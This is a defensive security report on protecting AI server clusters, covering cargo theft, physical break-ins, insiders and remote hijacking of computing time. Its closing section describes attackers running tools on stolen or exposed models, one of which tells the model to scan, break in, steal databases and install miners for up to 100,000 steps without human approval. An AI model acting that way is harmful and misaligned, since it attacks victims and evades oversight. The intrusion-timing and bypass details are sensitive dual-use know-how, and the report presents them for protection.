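CargoNet recorded 3,594 supply-chain crime events in the United States and Canada in 2025, almost the same number as in 2024, but the estimated loss rose by 60 per cent to nearly $725 million, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026). Of those events, 2,646 were confirmed thefts, with an average value of $273,990.

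The $725 million total, which equals 2,646 thefts multiplied by an average of $273,990, is an extrapolation because not every victim reports what a load was worth. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges 13% Year-Over-Year in Second Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that CargoNet applies average values to thefts with no reported value. Land Line's *FBI sounds the alarm about ‘cyber-enabled’ cargo theft* (2026) shows that the FBI uses the same total and average, so its figures probably come from CargoNet and can't count as independent confirmation.

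In the second quarter of 2026, cargo theft incidents fell 26 per cent from a year earlier, to 677. Estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026). The average loss per incident therefore roughly tripled, from about $148,000 to about $450,000.

Gangs stole fewer unattended trailers and containers, and fewer loads of food and drink, car parts and tyres. Events that CargoNet classes as plain theft fell from 488 to 378, while fictitious pickups fell only slightly, from 165 to 158. A few stolen loads of metal or computer equipment were worth many millions each. Computer equipment often travels as conventional dry freight, with the same security as a load of furniture.

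CargoNet's method probably magnifies the effect of these few loads. Thefts with a reported value averaged $564,009 in that quarter, and dividing the total loss by this average gives 540 thefts, so Verisk seems to have again applied the average to every theft. If half of the 540 victims had reported no value, a single $38 million theft would add $76 million to the estimate, because it would also raise the value that CargoNet assumes for thefts with no reported value. Losses almost certainly rose, but the exact factor is unreliable.

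The number of very large thefts is better evidence. Land Line's *Don't be a turkey* reports that CargoNet documented 19 thefts of $1 million or more in the third quarter of 2026, up from nine a year earlier. Estimated losses were $230.1 million for that quarter and $718.9 million for the year so far, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

Verisk's totals are also inconsistent. The first-quarter and second-quarter estimates add up to $436 million, but the later nine-month figure implies $489 million for the same six months. Late reports could explain that difference, but not why Verisk put losses for the first five months of 2026 at just over $121 million when it had already reported $131.6 million for the first three.

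The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) surveyed carriers and brokers and estimated losses at $18 million a day, which would be about $6.6 billion a year, nine times CargoNet's total for 2025. Overdrive's *Prime time for cargo theft* reports ATRI's finding that about 70 per cent of thefts from carriers were worth less than $50,000, whereas about 60 per cent of thefts from brokers and similar firms exceeded $100,000. Impersonation and other frauds were much more common among the brokers' losses.

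Many of the sources for these numbers and quotations have a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. Verisk sells theft-prevention services and Proofpoint sells computer security. That doesn't mean the thefts are invented, and Verisk also reports falling incident counts, which are unlikely to help its sales. FreightWaves notes that AI equipment accounts for a small part of cargo theft, that public reporting is incomplete, and that thefts may be rising simply because more of this equipment is on the road. NBC reports more than $100 million in stolen data-centre equipment since June 2026, but a dozen lorryloads could account for that sum. Nobody can work out an operator's chance of losing a shipment without knowing how many arrived safely.

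### Where the stolen hardware goes

Police have confirmed thefts and recoveries inside the United States, including the case of Meta's switches. In May 2026, Southern California authorities announced that they had seized $4 million in allegedly stolen cargo, including cooling equipment for data centres. In June, the sheriff's office in Cook County, Illinois, found two trailers near Chicago, one with copper wire from Alabama and the other with about $1 million in data-centre equipment from Florida. These finds are little help in estimating the share of stolen equipment that goes abroad, because American police can only recover what is still in the country.

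The claim that most stolen hardware leaves the country rests on the judgement of people in the trade. Scott Cornell, who chairs the American branch of the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), estimates that six or seven out of ten stolen loads of all kinds end up overseas, Tom's Hardware reports. Investigators also believe that thieves find foreign buyers before they take a load. Verified Carrier, a company that vets carriers, has seen suspicious activity linked to American cargo theft in India, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Colombia and Moldova, but those could just as well be the countries where the hackers are based as the ones where the goods end up.

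Evidence about where stolen AI hardware goes can be suggestive but inconclusive, as one large theft shows. *How cargo thieves are stealing millions of dollars in tech hardware*, a March 2026 forum post by the user mahatmakanejeeves, quotes a Washington Post article about a driver whose GPS tracking stopped an hour outside El Paso, Texas. The trailer was found days later in Irwindale, California, without its 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, which were worth $31 million. Irwindale is not far from the port of Long Beach, so the thieves may have shipped the goods abroad, but it is also in greater Los Angeles, where they could have found a warehouse or a local buyer.

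### Checks before the lorry leaves

Each control works against some of these methods and not others. The ratings below are judgements from how the thefts work, not test results:

| Control | False or bought carrier | Hijacked account | Complicit driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back on a number known beforehand | Good against false carriers | Good, unless the thieves also control the phones | No help |
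| Check for a recent change of ownership | Good against bought carriers | No help | Some help, if the carrier is new too |
| One-time release code | Good against false carriers | Good, if the code avoids the hijacked account | No help |
| Driver identity check | Some help | Little help if the driver is honest | Little help if the papers are real |
| Plain packaging and discreet listing | Some help | Little help | Little help |
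| Split loads | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Several independent trackers | Early warning | Early warning | Early warning, if he can't find them all |

Before releasing a load, the shipper should make a quick call to the carrier to ask whether it sent this driver. The number must come from an old invoice or contract, not from the email that announced the driver. The carrier's current public registration isn't a safe source either, because thieves alter such records, according to Particle.news' summary of the FBI's notice. Verisk adds that thieves also break into internet-based phone systems, so a thief may answer even if the shipper calls the right number. For a load worth millions, the shipper should speak to someone whose voice and face it knows, or send an employee to the carrier's office.

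Phoning a carrier will not reveal that criminals have bought it, because the person who answers really does run the company. Checking the date of its last sale helps. A shipper can also ask for the owner's name and compare it with older records, and VPN Central's *FBI Warns Cybercriminals Are Fueling a Surge in Cargo Theft Attacks* recommends watching registration and insurance details for unauthorised changes. Refusing every carrier sold in the past year would exclude some honest new owners, but an operator that moves servers twice a year can accept that.

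A release code is a one-time number that the shipper gives the carrier, and dock staff load the lorry only for a driver who presents it. The code is useless if thieves can read the mailbox it is sent to, so the shipper should send it through a channel other than email, shortly before collection. The contract can also make a new delivery address valid only after a named person at the operator confirms it on a known phone number, so that a thief can't redirect the load with one convincing email.

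Identity checks catch careless impostors. One of Pachuca's clients has started scanning driving licences to find fakes, according to TechSpot, and Cornell argues that thorough driver checks could prevent these thefts. But AI image generators have made false documents easier to produce, so staff should compare the driver's licence, face and number plates with details the carrier supplied in advance. Even these checks will not stop an honest driver who has been given false instructions or a real employee whom a gang has paid.

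Plain packaging hides the load from people in the yard, but not from thieves who spot the load-board clues Fortune described or who get into the broker's account and read the shipping documents. A small operator would gain more by keeping its load off the boards and asking the seller to book a known carrier directly. Avoiding deliveries around holidays would also help. Land Line reported that, over five years, 62 per cent of reported thefts in Thanksgiving week happened on the Tuesday or Wednesday before the holiday or the Monday after it.

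Splitting a load limits the damage from a single theft but doesn't lower the average loss by itself. If the six Oakland pallets had travelled on two lorries, a single theft would have cost $5.7 million instead of $11.4 million, but with the same risk per lorry, the chance of at least one theft would have nearly doubled. Splitting is worthwhile mainly when it keeps each load within an insurance limit or makes it less tempting to thieves. Each lorry should also carry equipment that works without the other lorry's load, because servers sit idle without their cables. In April 2026, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 network switch modules on their way from Mississippi to Texas.

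### Trackers, escorts and transport standards

An application monitored a tracker on the stolen Texas load, but investigators found that somebody had apparently spoofed the load's coordinates, IBTimes UK reports. Spoofing means feeding false positions to a tracker or to the system that displays them. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals, so false signals can produce a false position. Software can also replace the real coordinates with invented ones before they reach the person monitoring the load. Tom's Hardware describes a device that impersonated the GPS beacon and broadcast fake coordinates, but its account is too brief to show exactly which technique was used. The spoofing was worse than a dead tracker, because a lost signal would have prompted a phone call, while the false positions looked normal.

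A second tracker helps only if the same trick can't fool it. One device can go on the trailer and another inside a crate, and at least one should be able to estimate its position from mobile-phone masts as well as satellites. Somebody has to compare the readings during the journey and treat a disagreement as an alarm. An app on the driver's phone is the weakest choice, since the driver may be one of the thieves. A tracker fixed to the trailer can't locate goods that have been moved elsewhere. In both the 2025 Reno theft and the El Paso case, the thieves abandoned the trailer and kept the goods.

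If a lorry has only one escort car, thieves need to stop only that car. A second car following at a distance could keep the lorry in sight after a collision, though it adds to the cost. TechSpot reports that some escort companies now tell their drivers to call the emergency services as soon as they suspect that someone is following them. Drivers should alert the operator's monitoring staff at the same time, so that the staff can ask the police to stop the lorry while at least one tracker still shows where it is.

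TAPA publishes graded security standards for warehouses, trucking and parking sites, and companies can be certified to them. The standards are useful to an operator without a security department mainly because a contract can name a standard and a level instead of listing every lock and fence. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that carriers in ATRI's study used familiar measures, including driver training, locks, fencing, GPS tracking and geofencing, which raises an alarm when a vehicle leaves its planned area. Fencing and a rule about where drivers may leave trailers would have made the 2025 Reno theft much harder.

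A carrier's certificate does not cover an impostor using the carrier's name or a subcontractor hired at the last minute. The contract should therefore forbid the carrier to pass the load to another company without written consent, name the yards where the trailer may stop, and require a named person to receive the load at each handover, including at the operator's own dock. If nobody can be there when the lorry arrives, the delivery should wait.

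## Break-ins and insiders at the site

Once a cluster is installed, thieves have to come to the site, where the operator chooses the doors and sensors. Security engineers divide physical protection into deterrence (discouraging an attempt), detection (noticing one), delay (slowing it down) and response (sending people to stop it). Deterrence is the least dependable, because nobody can count the burglaries that a visible camera prevented, and a server that sells for $3 million in China is worth some risk to thieves. The operator can measure how many minutes detection and response take, and how many minutes the barriers delay an intruder.

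### The race between thieves and police

Police or guards interrupt a theft only if

delay remaining after detection > response time

The delay includes the time the thieves still need to break through doors, remove the machines and drive off. The response time starts when a sensor trips, so it includes the minutes somebody spends checking the alarm and phoning the police.

*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design manual, gives sample times for an intruder to get past each barrier. Climbing a fence takes 8 to 10 seconds, breaking through an outer door, window or wall takes one to two minutes, and breaking through a hardened inner door takes two to four minutes. The whole example takes 8 minutes 39 seconds, including a run across open ground and three minutes for work inside. Police are unlikely to reach an office park that quickly.

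A small office site has no fence, but heavy servers take longer to remove. The times below are assumptions for illustration:

| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Force the outer door | 2 | 16 |
| Cross the office | 1 | 14 |
| Force the server-room door | 3 | 13 |
| Open the locked rack | 2 | 10 |
| Disconnect and unbolt the servers | 5 | 8 |
| Carry them out and drive off | 3 | 3 |

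Suppose the police arrive 12 minutes after a sensor trips, because a monitoring company takes two minutes to check the cameras and call them, and the drive takes ten. If a sensor on the outer door trips at the first blow, the thieves need 16 more minutes, and the police arrive with four minutes to spare. If the only sensor is a contact switch on the server-room door, the same thieves, going through the same doors, need only ten more minutes when it trips, and the police arrive two minutes too late.

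A contact switch trips only when the door opens, so the three minutes the thieves spent forcing it gave the police no extra time. A vibration sensor on the same door would trip when the thieves started forcing it, with 13 minutes left, and the police would arrive just in time.

Training material from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, shows how to find the last useful place for a sensor by counting backwards from the thieves' exit. Its example assumes a response time of 100 seconds. It starts with the 10 seconds needed to get out over the fence, adds 30 for crossing the ground before it, and continues back along the route until the total exceeds the response time, at a step called the critical detection point. At the office site, loading, unbolting and opening the rack take only ten minutes in total, or 13 with the server-room door. Any sensor that trips after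 the thieves start on that door can provide evidence but can't bring the police in time.

This affects where an operator should spend money. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), course material on protecting research reactors, lists "delay after detection" among its principles. A contact switch triggers only when the door opens, so strengthening a front door that has no other sensor gives the police no extra time. Better locks or awkward bolts that added three minutes of work at the rack would have given the police enough time even at the site whose only sensor was on the inner door. The course also teaches balanced delay, meaning that every route in should take about as long. A steel door does not delay thieves who cut through the plasterboard wall around it.

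The timing rule overstates the operator's protection because it treats a theft as all or nothing. A crew that knows how long the police take can unbolt one server in a minute instead of emptying the rack in five. If loading it takes two minutes, the crew is gone after 11 minutes. The rule also uses fixed times, although police may be close by one night and busy the next. A better estimate multiplies three probabilities: that the sensor works, that the alarm gets through, and that help arrives in time. With assumed values of 90, 95 and 70 per cent, the chance of interrupting the theft is about 60 per cent. Even if help arrives in time, one unarmed guard may not be able to stop four men with crowbars.

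Spending two minutes checking the cameras is usually worthwhile, because many police forces give low priority to unverified alarms, most of which turn out to be false.

### The Icelandic burglaries

Between 5 December 2017 and 16 January 2018, burglars broke into four data centres in Iceland and took about 600 computers built to mine bitcoin. Police kept the burglaries secret until they had made 11 arrests, according to Data Center Dynamics' *11 arrested for stealing bitcoin servers from Icelandic data centers*. One of those arrested was a security guard, as *The big bitcoin heist*, an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, also notes.

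The most detailed public account is Modern Consensus' *New documents shine a light on Iceland’s ‘Bit Bitcoin Heist’*, which quotes police and court papers in a rough translation. In the second burglary it describes, in the town of Borgarnes, the thieves probably came in through an opening left by a broken ventilation unit. The building's computer system recorded the first machine going offline at 2.30 in the morning, and all 28 were disconnected within five minutes, or about 11 seconds each.

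On Christmas night, two men tried to enter another site through a window covered only by canvas. An alarm went off and they left with nothing. The contrast with Borgarnes supports the case for early detection, though two break-ins aren't enough to prove it.

The last burglary, at a data centre run by the IT company Advania, was the largest. Men in security uniforms switched off the alarm with a code and ran to the side of the building they wanted. They seemed to know where the cameras were and kept their faces and number plate out of view. The security company had stopped using that uniform in 2014, but the alarm code from 2014 still worked. Anyone who had learned the code since then, including former staff, could have passed it on. Police later found a hand-drawn plan of the server room in jeans belonging to the ringleader, Sindri Þór Stefánsson.

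The response to the burglary also took most of a day, a delay no sensor could have made up for. *The Big Icelandic Bitcoin Heist* (Seal, 2019) describes a lone night guard who had felt for some time that somebody was following him and who once woke to find his front door open. On the night of the burglary he fell ill, drove home at about 10 p.m. and fell asleep. He woke just before seven to find his tyres slashed, and police reached his house just after noon.

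According to the court papers, the guard on duty had phone links to Stefánsson, and prosecutors charged the guard along with the others. He denied taking part. Forensic Focus' *Case Study*, which promotes the phone-analysis company Cellebrite, lists the data centre's guard among those the court sentenced. This is presumably the guard Seal describes, since Seal mentions only one. Advania would have seen only an empty post whether the guard was ill, frightened or bribed. If guards had been required to check in every hour, with a replacement sent after one missed call, Advania would have discovered the gap by about 11 p.m., hours before the burglary.

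The Reykjanes District Court sentenced Stefánsson to four and a half years in prison and ordered the defendants to pay Advania 33 million krónur (about $274,000), according to Iceland Monitor's *Four and a half year of prison for bitcoin heist suspect* (2019). Police never recovered the machines.

The figures for the losses are rough. Most reports value the stolen hardware at about $2 million, but Crowdfund Insider's *Six Alleged Bitcoin Mining Equipment Thieves Convicted in Iceland*, citing the Icelandic outlet DV, gives about $872,000 in property and $846,000 in further damage. At least one of the machine counts must also be wrong. If 600 machines were stolen in total, with 550 taken from Advania, as Seal reports, and 28 from Borgarnes, the other two sites lost only about 22 between them, yet the court papers describe a large amount of stolen equipment at every site.

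Mining computers are also easier to steal than AI servers. Seal compares the size of each computer to two cartons of cigarettes, far smaller than even the GPU tray of a DGX B300.

### How rare such thefts are

Confirmed burglaries of working data centres appear to be rare. Recent press coverage of stolen AI hardware is about thefts from lorries, yards and warehouses. All the thefts Tom's Hardware listed in its October 2026 survey of stolen data-centre equipment happened in transit.

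Some other cases are not clear examples of computers being stolen from data centres. Police in Sterling, Virginia, charged three men after a burglary at a data-centre construction site, according to Baxtel, but the rental van they stopped held about $100,000 worth of copper wire. In Los Angeles, police found Bitcoin mining computers worth an estimated $579,000 in a van and a storage unit and arrested a man on suspicion of stealing them. CBS News' *$579K in stolen Bitcoin mining computers recovered and man arrested, LAPD says* does not report where the computers came from, so they may not have been taken from a data centre.

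Part of the explanation may be that some break-ins go unreported. An operator gains nothing by announcing that burglars got in, and Iceland's police withheld the news for weeks while the thieves were still at work. But a burglary on the scale of Advania's would be hard to hide from customers, insurers and staff for long. Thieves may also prefer to steal shipments, since in a fictitious pickup the warehouse loads the same goods for them, already crated.

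Past break-ins are a poor guide to future risk because the incentive to steal has changed so much. The Icelandic burglaries happened around the time bitcoin reached a record price of nearly $20,000, when a mining computer was worth many times what it sold for a year later. The high Chinese premium on B300 servers dates only from 2026. If shippers also start checking carriers properly, some gangs will look for easier targets, which could include server rooms in ordinary offices.

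### Layers an operator can afford

Much of the official advice on data-centre security comes from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) and the agency that replaced it in 2023, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). It mostly addresses large sites, so a small operator has to choose from it. The table below is a judgement about what is realistic:

| Layer | Office server room | Rented cage |
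|---|---|---|
| Fence and guards | Rarely; alarm the outer doors and windows instead | Supplied by the data centre; inspect before signing |
| Mantrap | Rarely; a card and a personal code on one door | Often at the entrance to the hall |
| Steel cage | Worthwhile if the walls are thin | Yes |
| Locked racks | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper sensors | Yes | Yes, with the data centre's consent |
| Cameras recording off site | Yes | Yes, with the data centre's consent |
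| Regular inventory | Yes | Yes |
| Control of parts leaving | Yes | Yes, shared with the data centre's loading dock |

A perimeter is most useful for early warning. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks* recommends training staff to recognise hostile reconnaissance, the visits criminals make to study a site. In Iceland a witness had noticed a large white van watching a data centre for several days, and another had seen people changing the number plates on a hired car. At least some of this information reached an employee of a security company. An office receptionist can also spot and report reconnaissance if she knows whom to tell. NPSA also notes that cooling systems create openings and expects many sites to need grilles on vents and ducts.

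A mantrap is a small space between two doors, the second of which opens only after the first has closed. It stops an intruder from slipping in behind somebody with a badge. Few offices have room for one, and a polite employee will hold an ordinary door open for someone carrying a large box. A camera at the server-room door and a rule that everyone badges in separately are cheaper, but they depend on employees not holding the door for each other, even when that feels rude.

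NPSA's *Data Centre Security* notes that when an operator rents space, the data centre is usually responsible for securing the perimeter, site and building, but that the operator should check the measures for itself. CPNI's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* suggests asking how many guards work on site, what they do, who staffs the control room, and whether customers may install their own sensors on their racks. The data centre should disclose these details under a confidentiality agreement while it is bidding for the contract. CPNI calls a visit the best check, and a visit at night would reveal more than one during the day.

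Renting space, unlike running a private server room, also means sharing a hall. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* points out that people a customer has never met may work close to its equipment. A cage keeps them away from it, provided the mesh runs up to the real ceiling and down through any raised floor. Cabinet makers often fit the same key to many racks, so the operator should replace the standard locks. CPNI's *The data hall* advises customers to find out which standard a lock has been tested to and where it fails. It also suggests comparing the access log with permits to work, which would reveal an engineer who entered on a night with no job scheduled.

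Tamper sensors include switches on rack doors, switches inside server cases, and software that notices when a machine goes offline. The system at Borgarnes logged each machine as the burglars unplugged it. An operator can have such software phone someone whenever several servers go offline within a minute. In the 16-minute example, this alarm would come with less than eight minutes left, too late for the police. But it would still work after a burglar had switched off the main alarm with a valid code. Power cuts and maintenance will cause false alarms, and an insider can announce maintenance that isn't happening.

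Burglars may take an on-site recorder, so cameras should send their footage elsewhere as they record. CPNI recommends considering both visible cameras and cameras hidden in racks, and warns that an attacker may be able to reach a networked camera system over the internet. The Advania footage showed no faces, and police built much of their case from phone records, a toll-booth camera and van-rental papers. Operators should therefore use cameras to verify alarms quickly and not expect them to identify the thieves.

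### Counting what is there

An inventory catches thefts that set off no alarm, but only if the count is hard to fake. In *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Scannell (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege the co-founder of Super Micro Computer and two other men used a company in Southeast Asia to divert $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. According to the indictment, two of the men filled a warehouse with dummy servers while the real ones were on their way to China. One of the manufacturer's auditors allegedly looked at photos and videos instead of the machines while being entertained at the company's expense. Prosecutors also say security cameras recorded people removing labels with hair dryers so they could put new serial numbers on the dummies.

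These are allegations about a smuggling scheme, and Supermicro, which the indictment does not name, says it is cooperating with investigators. But an employee could use the same tricks just as well to hide the theft of a single server, and counting boxes and stickers would not reveal any of them. The person counting should visit in person without notice, switch on a few machines chosen at random, and have them report the serial numbers of their GPUs, which a dummy can't do. That person should then check the numbers against purchase records kept by someone else.

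Parts often leave a data centre for legitimate reasons, and a faulty GPU tray on a trolley looks the same as a stolen one. Before a part leaves, one person should record its serial number and the manufacturer's return number, and a second person should check both at the door. The record should stay open until the manufacturer confirms that the part has arrived. If there is no confirmation after two weeks, someone should phone the manufacturer.

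Staff at a disposal firm can also steal the equipment they take away. *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices* (Staub, 2025) reports that a driver who collected such equipment for Wisetek in the Washington area pleaded guilty to stealing devices in 2023, including sensitive ones belonging to the federal government. Prosecutors said he and others resold the equipment and supplied fake certificates. Operators should therefore wipe machines before collection and check the firm's record of what it received against their own list.

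### How criminals recruit insiders

Most of the timing calculation does not hold for insiders. Someone with a badge can walk through the doors without delay, and someone with the alarm code can prevent detection altogether. An operator that spends its whole security budget on physical barriers is protected only against outsiders.

Ports have long dealt with corrupt insiders because cocaine traffickers need help to get their goods off the dock. In a 2023 study of EU ports, Europol described how traffickers use stolen container reference codes, which let a driver collect a container as if he were its rightful haulier. Older methods required bribing several people in the port, but a single corrupt employee can supply a code. A gang targeting a cluster would look for someone in a similar position who can issue a badge, disarm an alarm or sign out a part without anyone else's approval.

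Criminals have also bribed staff at technology companies, mostly for access to the companies' computers. US prosecutors found that Muhammad Fahd had paid employees at an AT&T call centre near Seattle, over about five years, to unlock phones so that they would work on other networks. When AT&T introduced a system that made this harder, he paid the employees to install malicious software that bypassed it. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents abroad to copy customer records and then demanded $20 million from the company. Neither case involved stolen hardware, but both show that gangs look for modestly paid staff with broad access, and night guards fit that description.

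RAND's experts rated bribery and extortion as much more feasible for a crime syndicate than planting a new employee. That is plausible if the gang is in a hurry, since a recruit may need months to be trusted with a key. The gap may be smaller at firms that hire remotely. American prosecutors have described a scheme that used other people's identities to place North Korean IT workers in jobs at more than 300 US companies. That scheme had a state behind it, not a crime syndicate. A remote worker also can't carry a server out of the building, but may well be able to change who has access to the server room.

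Contractors give criminals an easier way in. Cleaners, electricians, cooling engineers and removal firms need access, and the operator may never learn who is sent. Tom's Hardware reports that David Warrick of the freight-security company Overhaul told NBC that criminal syndicates had got into supply chains at every level, including among warehouse operators. The drivers suspected of complicity in the hijackings fit his description.

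Coercion is the hardest of these to notice because the insider may have nothing to gain, pass every background check and have no unexplained money. Whatever the Icelandic guard's part was, the sense of being followed and the open front door are the kind of thing a gang would arrange to frighten somebody.

### Controls on people, and collusion

Vetting works best against false identities and undisclosed convictions. An operator can check documents in person, call former employers on phone numbers it has found itself, and require contractors to name their staff in advance. It can't use these checks to predict whether an honest technician will run into debt three years later. Repeating them helps a little, as does having a manager who notices when somebody is in trouble and can offer a loan.

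Rotation means moving people between posts or shifts so that no one controls the same thing for long. A guard who can't predict which nights he will work is less useful to a gang, and compulsory holidays give a colleague the chance to notice missing stock. But a site with two administrators has nobody to rotate, and each change of duties lets another person learn the layout and routines. Rotating codes has fewer drawbacks. If everyone has a personal code that expires on their last day, a burglar can't use a former employee's code, and the log records whose code opened the door.

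Separation of duties means that no one person can order a server, receive it and record it in the inventory. An IT director in Redwood City, California, took more than 140 Apple laptops from his employer and agreed to repay losses of $535,800, according to The Star's *IT director stole more than 140 Apple laptops* (2024). One B300 server cost about that much in the US in spring 2026, so a dishonest director could now cause the same loss by taking a single machine. A three-person company can't separate every duty, but it can have its outside accountant check the serial numbers in the racks against purchase invoices twice a year.

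A two-person rule goes further by requiring two authorised people to be present for an act such as opening the cage. Its value depends on how independent they are of each other. Suppose that each of ten employees with access has a 5 per cent chance, independent of the others, of accepting a bribe. The chance that at least one would accept is about 40 per cent, but the chance that at least two would is only about 9 per cent. With three employees, the figures are about 14 per cent and less than 1 per cent, so one advantage of a small staff is that there are fewer people to corrupt. The gang also risks being reported each time it approaches an employee.

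This arithmetic assumes that one person's decision doesn't affect another's, which is often false. A corrupt technician knows which colleague is short of money and can recruit him with far less risk than a stranger could. Two people who always work together may trust each other so much that one signs without looking. Rotating the pairs helps. If a site rarely has two people in the building at night, the second can watch by camera from home and release the lock remotely, but will see only what the camera shows.

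The Supermicro indictment describes collusion that requiring staff to work in pairs would not have stopped. Prosecutors allege that executives at the Southeast Asian company helped to supply false documents, two of the defendants staged the warehouse, and an auditor stayed away. If that is right, several people who should have checked each other were working together, or had at least stopped checking. Only somebody outside the group could have exposed the scheme, by arriving unannounced and switching on a server. For a small operator, that outsider might be an insurer's surveyor or a technician from another firm, so long as they are paid the same whatever they find.

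Reports from staff offer the best chance of discovering a criminal's approach to an employee before anything is missing. In 2020 a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to install malicious software. The employee told the company, which went to the FBI, and agents arrested the man after recording his meetings with the employee. He later pleaded guilty. An offer is relatively easy to report because the employee has done nothing wrong yet. An employee who has already taken a small payment, or whose children a gang has threatened, has much more to fear from speaking.

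An employee threatened by a gang needs a contact outside the line of command, since the manager may be involved, and a written promise that they won't lose their job if they come forward early. The operator can't promise immunity from prosecution and shouldn't imply that it can. It can suspend the employee's access at once, on a pretext such as a faulty badge, so that the gang has less reason to keep threatening them. It can also tell the police before anyone confronts the suspects.

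Alarm companies also offer duress codes, which switch the alarm off as usual but silently call for help. They are useful when a burglar is standing beside the guard. A gang that knows about them may threaten the guard's family instead of the guard, so the operator has to agree with the police beforehand that officers will respond to a silent alarm without sirens and also go to the guard's home.

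## Remote hijacking of a cluster's computing time

Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that Google saw only a handful of cases of remote hijacking of AI computing time at the start of 2026, but that a real criminal ecosystem had since emerged, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

The word LLMjacking covers two kinds of theft. In one, the criminal uses the victim's account with a provider such as Google or OpenAI. The model runs on the provider's chips, and the victim gets a large bill. In the other, the criminal uses the victim's own processors, either by sending questions to a model the victim runs or by installing other software. Most of the published losses come from stolen accounts, but the main risk to a local cluster is unauthorised use of its processors. An operator that also rents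 hosted models has to guard against both.

| Way in | What the intruder controls | What the owner may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked key to a hosted model | The owner's account with the provider | A rising bill |
| Stolen login session | Whatever that user can reach | A login from an odd place |
| Exposed model server | The model's answers, sometimes the machine too | Slow replies, busy GPUs |
| Job scheduler | GPUs, up to the account's limit | Unfamiliar jobs in the queue |
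| Hardware management controller | The whole server, beneath its operating system | Perhaps an unplanned restart |

An API key is a long password that one program uses to call another. A session token is the piece of data that keeps a user logged in after the password check, so anyone who copies it is logged in too.

### Stolen access to hosted models

On 2 November 2026 Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, published a report on intrusions at banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies on three continents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before the intruders lost access. When the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, it put the worst case at $46,000 a day. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks'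 to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but none of the passages it quotes from Google gives so short a time.

Much of the stolen access goes to resale services that Google calls LLM Mixers. They pool stolen keys, meter each customer's use and hide where the requests come from. One of them, Jet Night, sold unlimited use for about $60 a month while comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. A criminal who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left one victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

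That works out at about 17 calls a second and $2 a call. Such a high price for a chat message suggests expensive models with very long requests. The total would also be about $125,000 an hour, far above the daily figure Google gives for other cases. The charges may have built up over more than the eight hours, but the press accounts don't make this clear.

Techzine cites an earlier campaign that resold access at 40 to 60 per cent below the retail price, while LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, reports discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. Jet Night has told customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims found the intrusion and cancelled their keys, so cancelling a key hurts the business.

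The pace can be much faster than Jet Night's. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that in May 2026 an intruder studied by the security company CrowdStrike sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limit slowed the traffic. Each request looked legitimate by itself, but the requests differed in length, model and region, which suggests that they came from many paying customers.

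One group collected keys that developers had accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub and first tested them with requests too small to set off an alarm. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that the victim had never enabled in its cloud account, so an operator can be billed for a service it doesn't use.

Users often connect to a local cluster through a gateway, a program such as LiteLLM that passes requests to several models and holds the keys to all of them. In one intrusion, the attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* warns that gateways attract attackers because they bring credentials, models and cloud permissions together. If a gateway serves both a rented model and a local cluster, an attacker who steals one administrator key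 can use both.

### Model servers that answer anyone

Many organisations run open-weight models with Ollama, free software that accepts requests without a password. By default it accepts them only from the machine it runs on, but people often change that setting so that colleagues can reach it, which may also expose it to anyone on the internet. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's account of a case from June, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. Ollama also runs on laptops and gaming PCs, so the count is weak evidence of how many expensive clusters are open.

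Researchers set up honeypots, decoys that look like careless installations, to study the people who find these servers. A model server keeps no memory between requests, so an attack tool has to send its full instructions with every request, and the decoy's owner can read them.

On 12 June 2026 Sysdig saw somebody connect an attack tool to an exposed Ollama server. The tool used the server's model to identify a target's software, match it with known flaws, write test attacks and choose the next step. One session lasted about eight and a half hours, and another two days later lasted about six and a half. The tool's most frequent task, performed well over a hundred times, was searching captured files for passwords and keys. A separate program checked whether each attack had worked, so the operator didn't have to rely on the model's output for that.

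The targets were all on private networks, and most were practice applications that the operator had set up. Clark says the operator's intention is unclear and could even be legitimate, although using somebody else's server without permission is not. Sysdig observed a stolen model being used to plan practice attacks, but no attack on a real victim.

Three of the models the tool requested were commercial models that an Ollama server doesn't offer, which suggests the operator had redirected a tool built for paid services to a free one. Three of the four open-weight models had between four and eight billion parameters, making them small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

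The security company Symantec caught a more aggressive tool in the summer of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, its instructions told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, scanning for targets, breaking into them, stealing databases and installing cryptocurrency miners. The request included about 74 tool descriptions. A day later, another address sent a disguised miner installation script that was apparently written for camera servers.

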